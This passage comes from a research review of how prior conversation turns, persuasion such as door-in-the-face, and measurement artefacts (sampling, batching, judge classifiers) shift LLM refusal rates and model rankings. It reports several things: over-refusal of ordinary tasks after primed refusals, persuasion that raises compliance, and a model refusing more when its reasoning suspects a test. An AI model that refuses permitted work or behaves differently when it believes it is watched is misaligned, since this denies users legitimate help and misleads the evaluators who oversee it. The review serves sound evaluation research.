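| Random text | Random text | 62.1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 77.2 |
| Empty | Empty | 53.9 | 22.0 | 56.7 | 36.1 | 65.3 |

Adding only the ordinary requests to a history of empty turns raises the average by about 17 points, and adding only the real replies raises it by about 8. Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests are the main cause. This also explains why majority label bias predicts so badly here. Under that bias, the model should copy the pattern of helpful replies, but the replies have less effect than the requests.

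The version with short agreements is the cleanest test of that prediction, because the agent answers every request with something like "Sure, I can help." The average safe rate rose to 81.3%, higher than with real replies. However, those histories also taught the models to answer in words without calling any tools. On API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 50.4% after 20 such turns. Part of its high safe rate may therefore come from a lost ability to use the tools it would need to do harm. This explanation fits Llama-3.3-70B less well, since its API-Bank accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 84.5% while its safe rate rose by 61 points.

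The averages also hide large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B's safe rate rose as much when random text replaced the ordinary requests as it did with the real conversation. After a single earlier exchange, its safe rate was between 35% and 43% in every version except the one with both sides empty. For this model, almost any text before the harmful request seems to help. Llama-3.3-70B's safe rate rose only 2 points with random requests and real replies, but 33 points with empty turns. Qwen3.5-9B had its highest safe rate when both the requests and the replies were random.

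When both sides of the warm-up turns were random or both were empty, the two Qwen3 models had lower safe rates than from a cold start. Qwen3-30B lost 10 points after 20 empty turns. These results contradict Sun and colleagues' claim that any preceding context improves safety over a cold start. A neutral filler turn, which an evaluator might add as a control, could therefore make one model look safer and another less safe.

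Their explanation is that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that is more careful with tools. Their evidence is that the models' hidden states move from a region associated with unsafe behaviour to one associated with safe behaviour as the number of tasks grows. But they drew the boundary between those regions using the models' eventual behaviour, so if behaviour becomes safer with more tasks, we would expect the hidden states to cross that boundary whatever the reason.

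Conversation length alone doesn't explain the results well either. A history with empty replies must be shorter than the real one, yet the two give nearly the same average. But very long prompts can produce refusals of their own. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of false-premise questions in a prompt of about 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues, who padded agent tasks with up to 800,000 tokens, suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they saw.

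A third possibility is that the tools make the cold condition unusual. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of them in ordinary chat, 55.1% when the prompt listed the relevant tools but asked for an answer in prose, and 9.6% when the prompt told it to use the tools. Refusal fell in all eight models, though the researchers had to measure it differently in the two settings, looking for tool calls in one and using a judge model in the other.

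Harmless text can also lower refusal if it is a list of tools. Such a list may push Llama-3.1-8B strongly towards calling a tool straight away, and almost any earlier exchange may weaken that push. This would fit both the model's 5.7% safe rate with no warm-up and the large effect of one random turn. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would be to give the same warm-up to a model with no tools and see whether the gain disappears.

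### A harmful task with several steps is a different test

Rodríguez and colleagues also compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of AgentHarm, and the result seems to conflict with the idea that earlier turns make agents safer. Refusal rates differed by only 6.3 percentage points on average, and refusal was higher in the multi-turn version for four models and lower for the other four.

But the harmful request still comes first in the multi-turn version, so there is no warm-up. The extra turns are the steps the agent takes to carry out the request, such as looking up a list of contacts and then writing to them. This comparison therefore varies how many turns the agent has to carry out the request, while Sun and colleagues vary what happens before it. A model that refuses will often do so at the first step, in which case both versions give the same result.

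The two versions also used different prompt formats and sets of tools, and Rodríguez and colleagues present the comparison only as a check on whether single-turn tests are good enough. For most of their models, single-turn tests seem to be good enough. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, with a refusal rate of 7.5% in one turn and 31.6% over several. Without it, the average difference is under 4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B also changed most in SODA, so its first reply in a tool setting might be especially unrepresentative of what it does later.

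### Does the extra caution spill over to ordinary requests?

Sun and colleagues measured over-refusal directly for only one kind of conversation history, in which the user made harmful requests and the assistant briefly declined each one. They then gave the agents either an ordinary task or a harmful one from AgentHarm.

| Model | Ordinary tasks refused, cold | After 20 refusals | AgentHarm safe rate, cold | After 20 refusals |
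|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 14.8% | 35% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.8% | 27% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 5.9% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 6.8% | 66% | 82% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 15.7% | 20.8% | 74% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.8% | 1.8% | 74% | 81% |

Here majority label bias gets the direction right for over-refusal: after a run of refusals, every model refused more ordinary tasks.

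Demonstrations of refusing made two models less safe on AgentHarm. After 20 of them, Qwen3-30B handled only 22% of the harmful tasks safely, down from 63%. On SODA, the same treatment brought every model to at least 90%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the refusals confused some models, partly because they weren't in the models' own words, but they don't test this. A context that makes a model more cautious on one benchmark may therefore not do so on another.

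Equivalent over-refusal figures are missing for harmless warm-up. Sun and colleagues write that real interaction improves safety without causing over-refusal, but they measured accuracy on two tests of ordinary tool use rather than over-refusal itself. After 20 real tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on both tests. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain, from 79.6% to 87.3% on API-Bank, and no model lost more than about 3 points on either test.

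This rules out a general collapse into refusing, but not a moderate rise in over-refusal. Accuracy counts both refusals and mistakes as failures, so if the warm-up helps a model use its tools correctly, that gain can hide some new refusals. The tasks are also plainly harmless, so they could miss a change that appears only with more ambiguous requests, as in Yang and colleagues' chat experiments. The missing experiment is to run the SODA warm-up before the safe questions in XSTest.

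Until someone does that, it isn't clear whether the warm-up makes agents better at recognizing harmful requests or just more reluctant in general. Sun and colleagues recommend that deployers put agents through five to ten ordinary tasks before users reach them. Whether that is good advice depends on which effect the warm-up has.

### Harmless words that turn answers into refusals

Text unrelated to harm can increase over-refusal. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a short statement of distress to the start of a request, such as "I feel overwhelmed. My body feels tense." The control version began with a similarly worded calm statement, so both versions opened with feelings. The statement is part of the user's message, not a warm-up turn, but the design isolates one property of the text before a request unusually well.

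With the distressed opening, refusals of benign requests rose from 18.23% to 21.35% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.73% to 22.92% for Qwen3-8B. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed because both models already refused nearly all of them, so a test with only harmful requests would not have revealed the increase.

These percentages average three sets of requests, with only 128 benign requests in total. The percentages for each set imply that Llama-3.1-8B went from 22 refusals to 25, which is weak evidence of an effect. Qwen3-8B went from 8 to 27, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

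Even that rise may partly reflect how Miao and colleagues counted refusals. Their program treats a reply as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", but a model may well say "I'm sorry you're feeling this way" before answering in full. When they sorted the same replies by whether each one answered the question, they found only 18 non-answers from Qwen3-8B, so at least 9 of its 27 "refusals" contained an answer. They don't report the same sorting for the calm version, so the true increase is unknown.

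The program can also undercount unanswered requests. In a further test, Miao and colleagues had a model rewrite the requests so that the distress was part of the question. The measured refusal rate fell to 5.65% for Qwen3-8B and 7.26% for Llama-3.1-8B, but many replies comforted the user without addressing the question. Counting these, Qwen3-8B failed to answer 38 of 124 benign requests, compared with 18 of 128 when the distress came first.

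## Can the same priming turns change which model looks more cautious?

In the agent tests by Sun and colleagues, ordinary warm-up tasks narrowed the gap between models, and two pairs of models swapped rank by a few points. The swap was much bigger in Jordan's experiment on commercial chat models, where one earlier exchange raised the compliance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude looked more cautious than GPT without that exchange and less cautious after it.

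The experiment tests door-in-the-face, a technique from social psychology in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request.

### Sixty requests for an opinion

All 60 test requests follow one template, which asks for a single negative opinion about some kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems. They aren't dangerous, but models often decline them.

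Jordan sent each request to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in four arms:

- cold, as the only user message
- after a larger request, which told the model to rank every institution of that kind, call the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed
- after a warm-up, a neutral factual question on the same subject
- after an unrelated refusal, where the opening message was the larger request from an item on a different subject

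Each model wrote its own reply to the opening message, and that reply stayed in the conversation. Ten repeats of each request gave 600 conversations per model in each arm.

Two judge models, neither from the tested model's developer, then labelled the final reply without seeing the earlier turns. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges labelled it "complied". Refusals, partial answers, questions back to the user and replies on which the judges disagreed all counted as non-compliance.

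One minus the compliance rate is an upper limit on the refusal rate. The two are close for some models. In a separate cold screening, Opus 4.8 refused 96.3% of the requests, Opus 4.5 refused 95.0% and Sonnet 5 refused 78.8%, each within about two points of the model's non-compliance rate in the main experiment. The results for Gemini 3 Flash are less certain because the judges disagreed on 20.2% to 28.5% of its replies, depending on the arm. Depending on how those replies are classified, the larger request might have changed its compliance by anywhere from −27.2 to +18.0 points.

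Jordan doesn't split the non-compliant replies into refusals and other kinds for each arm. "More cautious" here just means less likely to comply.

| Model | Cold | After warm-up | After larger request | Effect of warm-up | Effect of larger request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | −18.5 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | −3.7 | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | −6.2 | +25.8 |
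| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | −15.6 | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −29.5 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −17.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | −34.5 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −24.0 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −10.5 | −2.2 |

(The first three columns of figures are compliance rates. The effects are differences from the cold condition in percentage points.)

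The larger request raised compliance significantly in four Anthropic models and lowered it significantly in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance.

### How two models trade places

The same priming turns can change which model looks more cautious because they can affect each model differently. Without priming turns, Opus 5 complies 29.5 percentage points less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger request raises Opus 5's compliance rate by 36.5 points and lowers Sol's by 15.5, shifting the gap by 52.0 points. Opus 5 then complies 22.5 points more often than Sol.

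The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Even at the least favourable ends of the two 95% intervals (+28.2 for Opus 5 and −8.3 for Sol), the gap would move by 36.5 points, more than the 29.5 needed to reverse the order. In a second set of cold and larger-request figures, which Jordan reports alongside the unrelated-refusal arm, the gap goes from −32.0 to +24.3.

The warm-up question barely changed the compliance gap between Opus 5 and Sol. It lowered Opus 5's compliance by 18.5 points and Sol's by 17.8, so the gap went from −29.5 to −30.2. An evaluator who tried only that priming turn could easily conclude that context affects both models equally.

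You can't tell from a model's cold rate how it will respond to an earlier turn. Opus 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each comply with 24% to 30% of the requests when cold. After the larger request, Opus 5 complies with 65.8%, Haiku 4.5 with 13.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1.7%. When Jordan compared Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro request by request, the effect was higher for Opus 5 on 50 of the 60 requests and higher for Gemini on one. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models, 13 change order between the cold and larger-request arms, though a few of those were nearly tied to begin with.

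### Did Opus 5 really refuse the larger request?

The label "after a refusal" describes this arm well for most of the models, but less well for Opus 5, which strictly refused the larger request in only 57.5% of trials. In many of the other trials it gave a partial answer, and a partial ranking may already contain the opinion that the test request asks for. Of the 15 Opus 5 opening replies that Jordan read by hand, seven were full refusals and four gave the whole ranking.

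Opus 5 complied with the test request 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the larger request in at least 86% of trials, and its overall compliance rate in this arm was 43.3%. So the two models look about equally cautious if we consider only clean refusals.

But that comparison is biased against Opus 5, because the requests whose larger version it refuses are probably also ones it is less likely to answer cold. Jordan compared Opus 5's compliance on each request with its cold rate for the same request, using only trials where it had refused the opening request. Compliance still rose by 33.7 points, or 27.0 with every trial weighted equally. So the earlier refusal seems to raise Opus 5's compliance, but it is less certain whether a refusal alone would make it comply more often than Sol on the same requests.

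An evaluator who sent both models the same user messages would still see the full 52-point shift. Part of it comes from differences in the models' opening replies, a common problem when each model writes its own turns.

### A refusal on another subject

The unrelated-refusal arm helps here because a ranking of airlines can't contain an opinion about advertising agencies. Jordan used each larger request equally often as a related and an unrelated opening, and models declined it at rates that differed by no more than 1.7 points between the two uses. This table uses the second set of cold and larger-request figures.

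| Model | Cold | After unrelated refusal | After related larger request | Effect of unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 18.3% | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 36.3% | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% | −23.8 |
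| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | −11.8 |

Opus 5 overtakes Sol in this arm too, by 44.0% to 35.3%. The reversal is smaller than with the related request, but it can't come from an answer that Opus 5 had already given. It could still come partly from a habit of answering, since Opus 5 will also have partly fulfilled some of these openings.

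An unrelated refusal earlier in the conversation significantly lowered compliance for five of the nine models, but raised it for two Opus models. Running these 60 requests one after another in a single conversation might therefore make Haiku 4.5 look very strict and Opus 5 unusually willing, even though the two comply at similar rates when each request is sent with no earlier turns.

All nine models complied more after the related larger request than after the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was significant in seven. Jordan attributes this to the concession, because only the related version lets the user ask for less of the same thing. But only the unrelated version changes the subject, which could also explain the difference. Separating the two explanations would require an arm with a harmless question on an unrelated subject, which Jordan leaves to future work.

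### The choice of baseline

The harmless warm-up lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The drop was statistically significant in seven of them. The other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, started with compliance so low that it could barely fall further.

Using the warm-up arm as the control would have been misleading here, although many experimenters would choose it because it has the same number of turns as the larger-request arm. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 1.7% of the time after the larger request, 0.7% after the warm-up, and 24.7% in the cold condition. The larger request seems to raise compliance in all nine models when compared with the warm-up, but it lowers compliance in four when compared with the cold condition. Jordan calculates that using the warm-up as the baseline would change the qualitative conclusion for five of the nine models.

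Both comparisons are valid. The cold baseline shows how far off a published single-prompt rate would be in this conversation, while the warm-up baseline shows how one two-turn conversation differs from another.

How an experimenter produces the earlier turn also matters. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that effect sizes varied substantially with how they put each persuasion principle into the prompt.

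### Requests from public benchmarks

Most safety suites test things very different from opinions about advertising agencies. To see whether the effects generalize, Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public suites and looked for borderline prompts, which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. The search excluded harmful-tier prompts, so the borderline ones are harmless or controversial. Six models went through the same four arms, with one trial per arm and a separate set of borderline prompts for each model.

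The gain in compliance from the larger request disappeared. Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often than when asked cold, with a 95% interval from −33.3 to +6.7. Thirty prompts are too few to establish a drop, but the interval rules out anything like the 36.5-point rise. GPT-5 mini had the highest estimate of any model, at +4.0 points, which wasn't significant.

The warm-up effect also disappeared. Compliance was about the same with a warm-up question as without one, or slightly higher. So the finding that one harmless question lowers compliance in nine commercial models applies to these opinion requests and may not apply to much else.

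The effect of an unrelated refusal did carry over, lowering compliance in all five models with at least 20 prompts. This included Opus 5, the exception on the opinion requests. Its compliance fell by about 17 points here but rose by 16.8 points on the opinion requests. The same kind of earlier turn can evidently raise or lower the same model's compliance, depending on the test request.

On the benchmark prompts, earlier refusals moved the measurable models in the same direction, with estimates from about −6 to −28 points. This weakens the case for expecting a reversal as dramatic as the one between Opus 5 and Sol, which moved in opposite directions, in an ordinary safety evaluation. Unequal effects in the same direction can still reverse a close ranking. The benchmark run can't check the Opus 5 and Sol reversal because only nine prompts qualified for Sol, and it can't rank models directly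 because each model had different prompts.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) offers broader but weaker evidence on rankings. It scores models on single requests and on continuing conversations, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.732. GLM-4-32B is sixth on single requests and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite drops from third to eighth. The two tracks use different test items, so the changes may come from the items and not from the earlier turns. In Jordan's experiment, which uses the same test requests in both conditions, the correlation between the cold and larger-request rankings is about 0.43.

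It is also unclear how much a first refusal should count as caution. When Zheng and colleagues grouped conversations by how much help the first reply gave, all the groups ended up about equally harmful once the user had explained a harmless purpose, at 3.0 to 3.3 on their five-point scale. A hard refusal at the start gave no lasting advantage. (Their statistical model does find that a safer first reply predicts a safer conversation, so the first turn isn't worthless as a measure.)

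### The scope of a refusal

Jordan suggests that models tend to continue the policy set out in their previous reply, so their next answer depends on how much that reply ruled out. If a model declines to rank every advertising agency because no objective ranking exists, it can still give one personal opinion when asked without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write ten fake reviews, that refusal also covers a request for one.

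This fits the difference between the two sets of requests. Two coding agents read cold refusals of the 60 opinion requests and agreed that 53 rested on a lack of knowledge and none on the request being wrong in itself. A third agent read 20 refusals of benchmark prompts and classed them all as objections to the act. Most of the refused benchmark prompts are also requests for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send.

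In a related test, Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content and had a model rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The tested models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. This shows that refusal depends strongly on what the user asks for, but it is little evidence about the effect of an earlier turn, because each request was sent without one.

The scope explanation accounts less well for the differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same pairs of messages as Opus 5 and went from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan attributes this to a second component, a response to earlier refusals that varies by model family, but this mostly labels the difference without explaining it. Model family also fits the results only loosely, since Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 come from the same developer but moved in opposite directions.

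None of the 5,400 replies in this arm mentions a persuasion tactic, which counts against the idea that the models whose compliance fell had detected one. However, a model could react to a tactic without mentioning it.

### How much comes from the starting point?

The size of an effect in percentage points depends partly on a model's baseline compliance rate. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a 5% rate to 12.5% and a 50% rate to 73.1%, so part of an apparent difference in sensitivity between models can come from their different baselines.

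The cold rates in this experiment run from 3.7% to 58.8%, so the problem is a real one. Converting the average rates to log-odds gives a different order:

| Model | Effect of larger request, points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +36.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +25.8 | +1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +16.7 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +13.7 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | +5.2 | +0.2 |
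| Gemini 3 Flash | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −15.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −16.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −23.0 | −2.9 |

Opus 5 has by far the largest gain in points but only the third largest in log-odds. One of Jordan's arguments also looks weaker in log-odds. Jordan argues that the effect doesn't follow capability because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but has a smaller effect. The effect for Opus 4.8 is about half the size of the effect for Opus 4.5 in points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds.

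The warm-up gives the opposite result. It lowered the refusal rates of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by almost the same number of points, so the gap between them barely changed. But in log-odds, Opus 5 fell by 1.2 and Sol by 0.7. Two models can therefore differ in sensitivity and still keep the same gap, if their starting rates offset the difference.

Different starting points can't explain why Opus 5 and Sol moved in opposite directions, because a rise in percentage points is also a rise in log-odds. But they do affect how confident we can be that Sol's compliance fell. On 26 of the 60 requests, Sol was at its ceiling when cold, so its compliance could only go down. On the other 34, it fell by 13.5 points. To guard against chance, Jordan used half of the cold repeats to identify the ceiling requests and the other half to measure the baseline. The drop was then 12.1 points and no longer quite significant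 (p = 0.064). The models would still have switched places if Sol's compliance had not changed, because Opus 5's rose by 36.5 points and the gap between them when cold was 29.5.

The 29.5-point cold gap doesn't show that Opus 5 is more cautious than Sol in general. Jordan kept a request only if Opus 5 had refused it at least once in four cold attempts, and only 116 of 400 candidates passed. Jordan didn't apply the same screen to Sol, which had written most of the candidates. This selection makes Opus 5 look more cautious than it would on the full list. The context effects are more reliable because Jordan measured the cold rates again in the main experiment instead of reusing the screening results.

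Both the gap and the effects may have changed since Jordan collected the conversations in August 2026. Of the nine models, only GPT-5 mini was a fixed version. Providers can replace the other eight with new models under the same names.

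## How much of a difference comes from sampling, serving or judging instead?

Two context arms can produce different refusal rates even if the model stays the same and the context has no effect. Models choose their words partly at random, servers can compute the same reply slightly differently from run to run, and judges can mislabel one arm's replies more often than the other's. An artificial history may also look like a test, and some models refuse more when a conversation looks like one.

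### Random sampling

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the random choice of words). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

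Larsen's stability index is 1 for a prompt that always gets the same label. It averaged 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1. With all temperatures pooled, 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts scored below 0.8, which Larsen counts as unstable.

In the study's first version, from December 2025, a single reply got the same label as the majority of the 20 replies 92.4% of the time. The October 2026 revision gives 92.5%, and only for Llama 3.1 8B. With the temperature fixed, a single reply matched the majority of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0.

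A refusal rate is much steadier than these figures suggest, because some prompts flip towards refusal while others flip away from it. Let d be the average chance that a single reply differs from its prompt's usual label. With one reply to each of N prompts,

standard error of the refusal rate ≤ √( d / N )

This holds because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome never exceeds the probability of the less likely answer. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7, d is about 0.072, so the standard error on a test with 440 requests, such as SORRY-Bench, is at most 1.3 percentage points. Two arms with no context effect would differ by less than about 3.5 points 95% of the time.

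Labels for individual requests are much less reliable. With the same d, roughly 7% to 14% of requests would get different labels in two identical arms. A list of requests that "changed" after a priming turn is therefore weak evidence of an effect unless the changes mostly go one way.

Xie and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench three times on 26 open models and found that random sampling generally made a negligible difference to the overall rate. They also compared temperature 0.7 with temperature 0 on six models. The share of requests fulfilled changed by 1 to 5 points, and they describe the two sets of results as closely aligned. But Vicuna's rise from 32% to 37% is more than random sampling would usually produce, if Vicuna is about as steady as Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature can evidently shift the rate as well as add noise, so both arms of a comparison need the same temperature.

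### Batches and rounding

At temperature 0 a model picks its most likely next word, so five runs of the same prompt should give identical replies. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies for 73.4% of prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Larsen suspects that the differences between runs come from how servers batch requests.

Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A server may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which slightly changes the model's score for each possible next word. The highest-scoring word usually stays the same, but it can change when two words are nearly tied, and the rest of the reply then continues from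 a different word. If one of them begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, the label can change too.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), accepted at an ICML workshop, compares replies to the same prompt under different batch conditions at temperature 0. Across three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of the labels assigned by an automatic scorer changed on safety prompts, compared with 0.14% on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions.

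Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer no longer recognised. This lowered the estimate for safety prompts to about 0.16%, nearly the same as the uncorrected figure for ordinary questions. The estimate depends on a single reviewer, but a larger test of 15 models also found no sign that batching affects refusals in particular, since labels changed about equally often on both kinds of prompt. Depending on the model, 0.00% to 2.39% of safety labels changed. These figures are probably too high because nobody checked the automatic labels by hand.

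To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, 22 of the 55 labels changed again. With a setting that makes the computation independent of batch size, no labels changed and the text of every reply stayed the same. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the changes on that system. Because these prompts were already known to be sensitive, 22 out of 55 isn't a typical rate.

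Batching mostly adds noise to a comparison between context arms. It could add a bias if the server handles the arms differently, for example by putting fewer requests in a batch when each has a long history. Even then, a 10-point shift would require an effect far larger than any Kadadekar found.

Mistakes in the chat format can have a larger effect. In 2024, Xie and colleagues removed the markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The share of unsafe requests that Llama 2 fulfilled rose from 14% to 44% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 12% to 28% for the 70-billion one. The share rose from 18% to 26% for Gemma 7B and barely changed for two Llama 3 models. A system prompt with instructions to be safe and helpful lowered fulfilment by 8 to 16 percentage points across the five models, and one with instructions only to be helpful lowered it by 2 to 11.

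These models are old, but the risk remains for anyone who writes their own test program. Conversations with earlier turns contain more formatting markers than single requests, so a formatting mistake could affect only the test conditions with earlier turns and look like a context effect.

### The judge

Xie and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels on 4,400 replies. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0% when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 100% when they always agree. Matching keywords such as "I cannot" scored 37%. WildGuard, the classifier that Dai and Patel used in their order experiments, scored 61%, GPT-4o 79%, and small models fine-tuned on human labels about 81%.

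Two judges can also give different refusal rates for the same replies. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label 35,005 replies. They agreed on 89.1%, but the refusal rate was 87.0% with the Llama judge and 80.4% with the Claude judge. In the most common disagreement, the Llama judge labeled a reply a refusal and the Claude judge labeled it a partial answer. If a judge is equally strict in both arms of an experiment, much of this difference cancels out when the arms are compared.

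How a judge handles partial answers also affects how stable the results look. With three labels, 24.9% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B changed label at least once in 20 runs. Counting partial answers as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals reduced it to 11.4%.

The judge can be inconsistent too. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies at temperature 0 to 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts the Claude judge labelled the identical replies differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on 1 of 643 such prompts. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

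The earlier turns may influence a judge that sees them. Sun and colleagues' judge read the whole conversation, whereas Jordan's judges labelled the final reply without the earlier turns. Nobody has tested how much priming turns change a judge's labels, but Xie and colleagues found that adding labelled examples to a judge's own prompt barely affected GPT-4o's agreement with people, while lowering Mistral 7B's from 54% to 14% and Llama 3 8B's from 39% to about 1%. They attribute abnormally low scores to judges that declined to give a verdict, which they counted as disagreement, so a judge's own refusals can also distort a measured refusal rate.

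Hiding the earlier turns has a cost, since a judge may misread a short reply such as "The same as before" without them.

### When a change of style changes the label

The wording of a refusal strongly affects some judges. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine safety classifiers, which are models that label text as harmful or harmless. They added one sentence of refusal to replies that people had labelled harmful and left the rest unchanged.

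WildGuard was the most sensitive. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its label from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of 282 harmful replies, compared with only 0.7% for three neutral sentences. WildGuard had labelled only 67.4% of the replies harmful to begin with, so the refusal sentences could reverse more than half of its correct labels.

The likely reason is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "harmless". Two classifiers trained on more varied safe replies changed their labels only about as often for refusal sentences as for neutral ones.

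Five of the classifiers also label refusals directly, which matters more for a refusal rate. Adding a single refusal sentence changed WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal for 33.3% of the replies on average, and at least one of the three sentences changed it for 51.5%. Whether the new label is wrong depends on whether the evaluator counts replies that decline and then answer as refusals.

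Earlier text can cause the same kind of relabelling by changing how a model words its answers. As Dai and Patel found, models copy stock phrases from demonstrations. If R is the true refusal rate, s is the share of real refusals that the judge labels correctly, and f is the share of other replies that it mistakes for refusals, then

measured refusal rate = s · R + f · (1 − R)

Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests in both arms, but in the arm with earlier refusals, half of its helpful answers open with an apology and a sentence of refusal before giving the same help. If the judge mislabels a third of those answers as refusals, the measured refusal rate rises by 0.6 · ½ · ⅓ = 0.10, or 10 points. The evaluator would report that the earlier refusals made the model refuse more, although it helped just as often in both arms.

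A judge can also make the opposite error. Xie and colleagues describe a reply that was a detailed bulleted list but did not serve the request's harmful purpose, and their fine-tuned judge labelled it as fulfilment. A context that encourages lists could therefore lower the measured refusal rate.

### Signs of a test

A scripted or repetitive history might make a model suspect it is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied how such suspicion relates to refusal in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it replies. They chose 55 harmful prompts that often led the model to mention a test and collected 500 replies to each.

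On 52 of these prompts, the model refused 63.3% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test and 36.3% when it didn't. Part of this 27-point gap comes from differences between the prompts, since the gap shrinks to 21 points when each prompt has equal weight. Over all 55 prompts, the model refused 79.8% of the time when it thought the user was testing its limits and 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities.

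To find out whether the sentence about a test caused the refusals, the researchers cut the reasoning either just before or just after it and let the model continue. They compared only the continuations that didn't mention a test. Keeping the sentence raised refusals by 0.77 points when it was about abilities, which was not significant, and by 3.94 points when it was about limits.

Zhuang and Aranguri do not treat these figures as causal effects, because the comparison selects replies by what happened after the cut. The figures also depend on the averaging method. Pooling the same continuations gives differences of 12.0 and 7.9 points.

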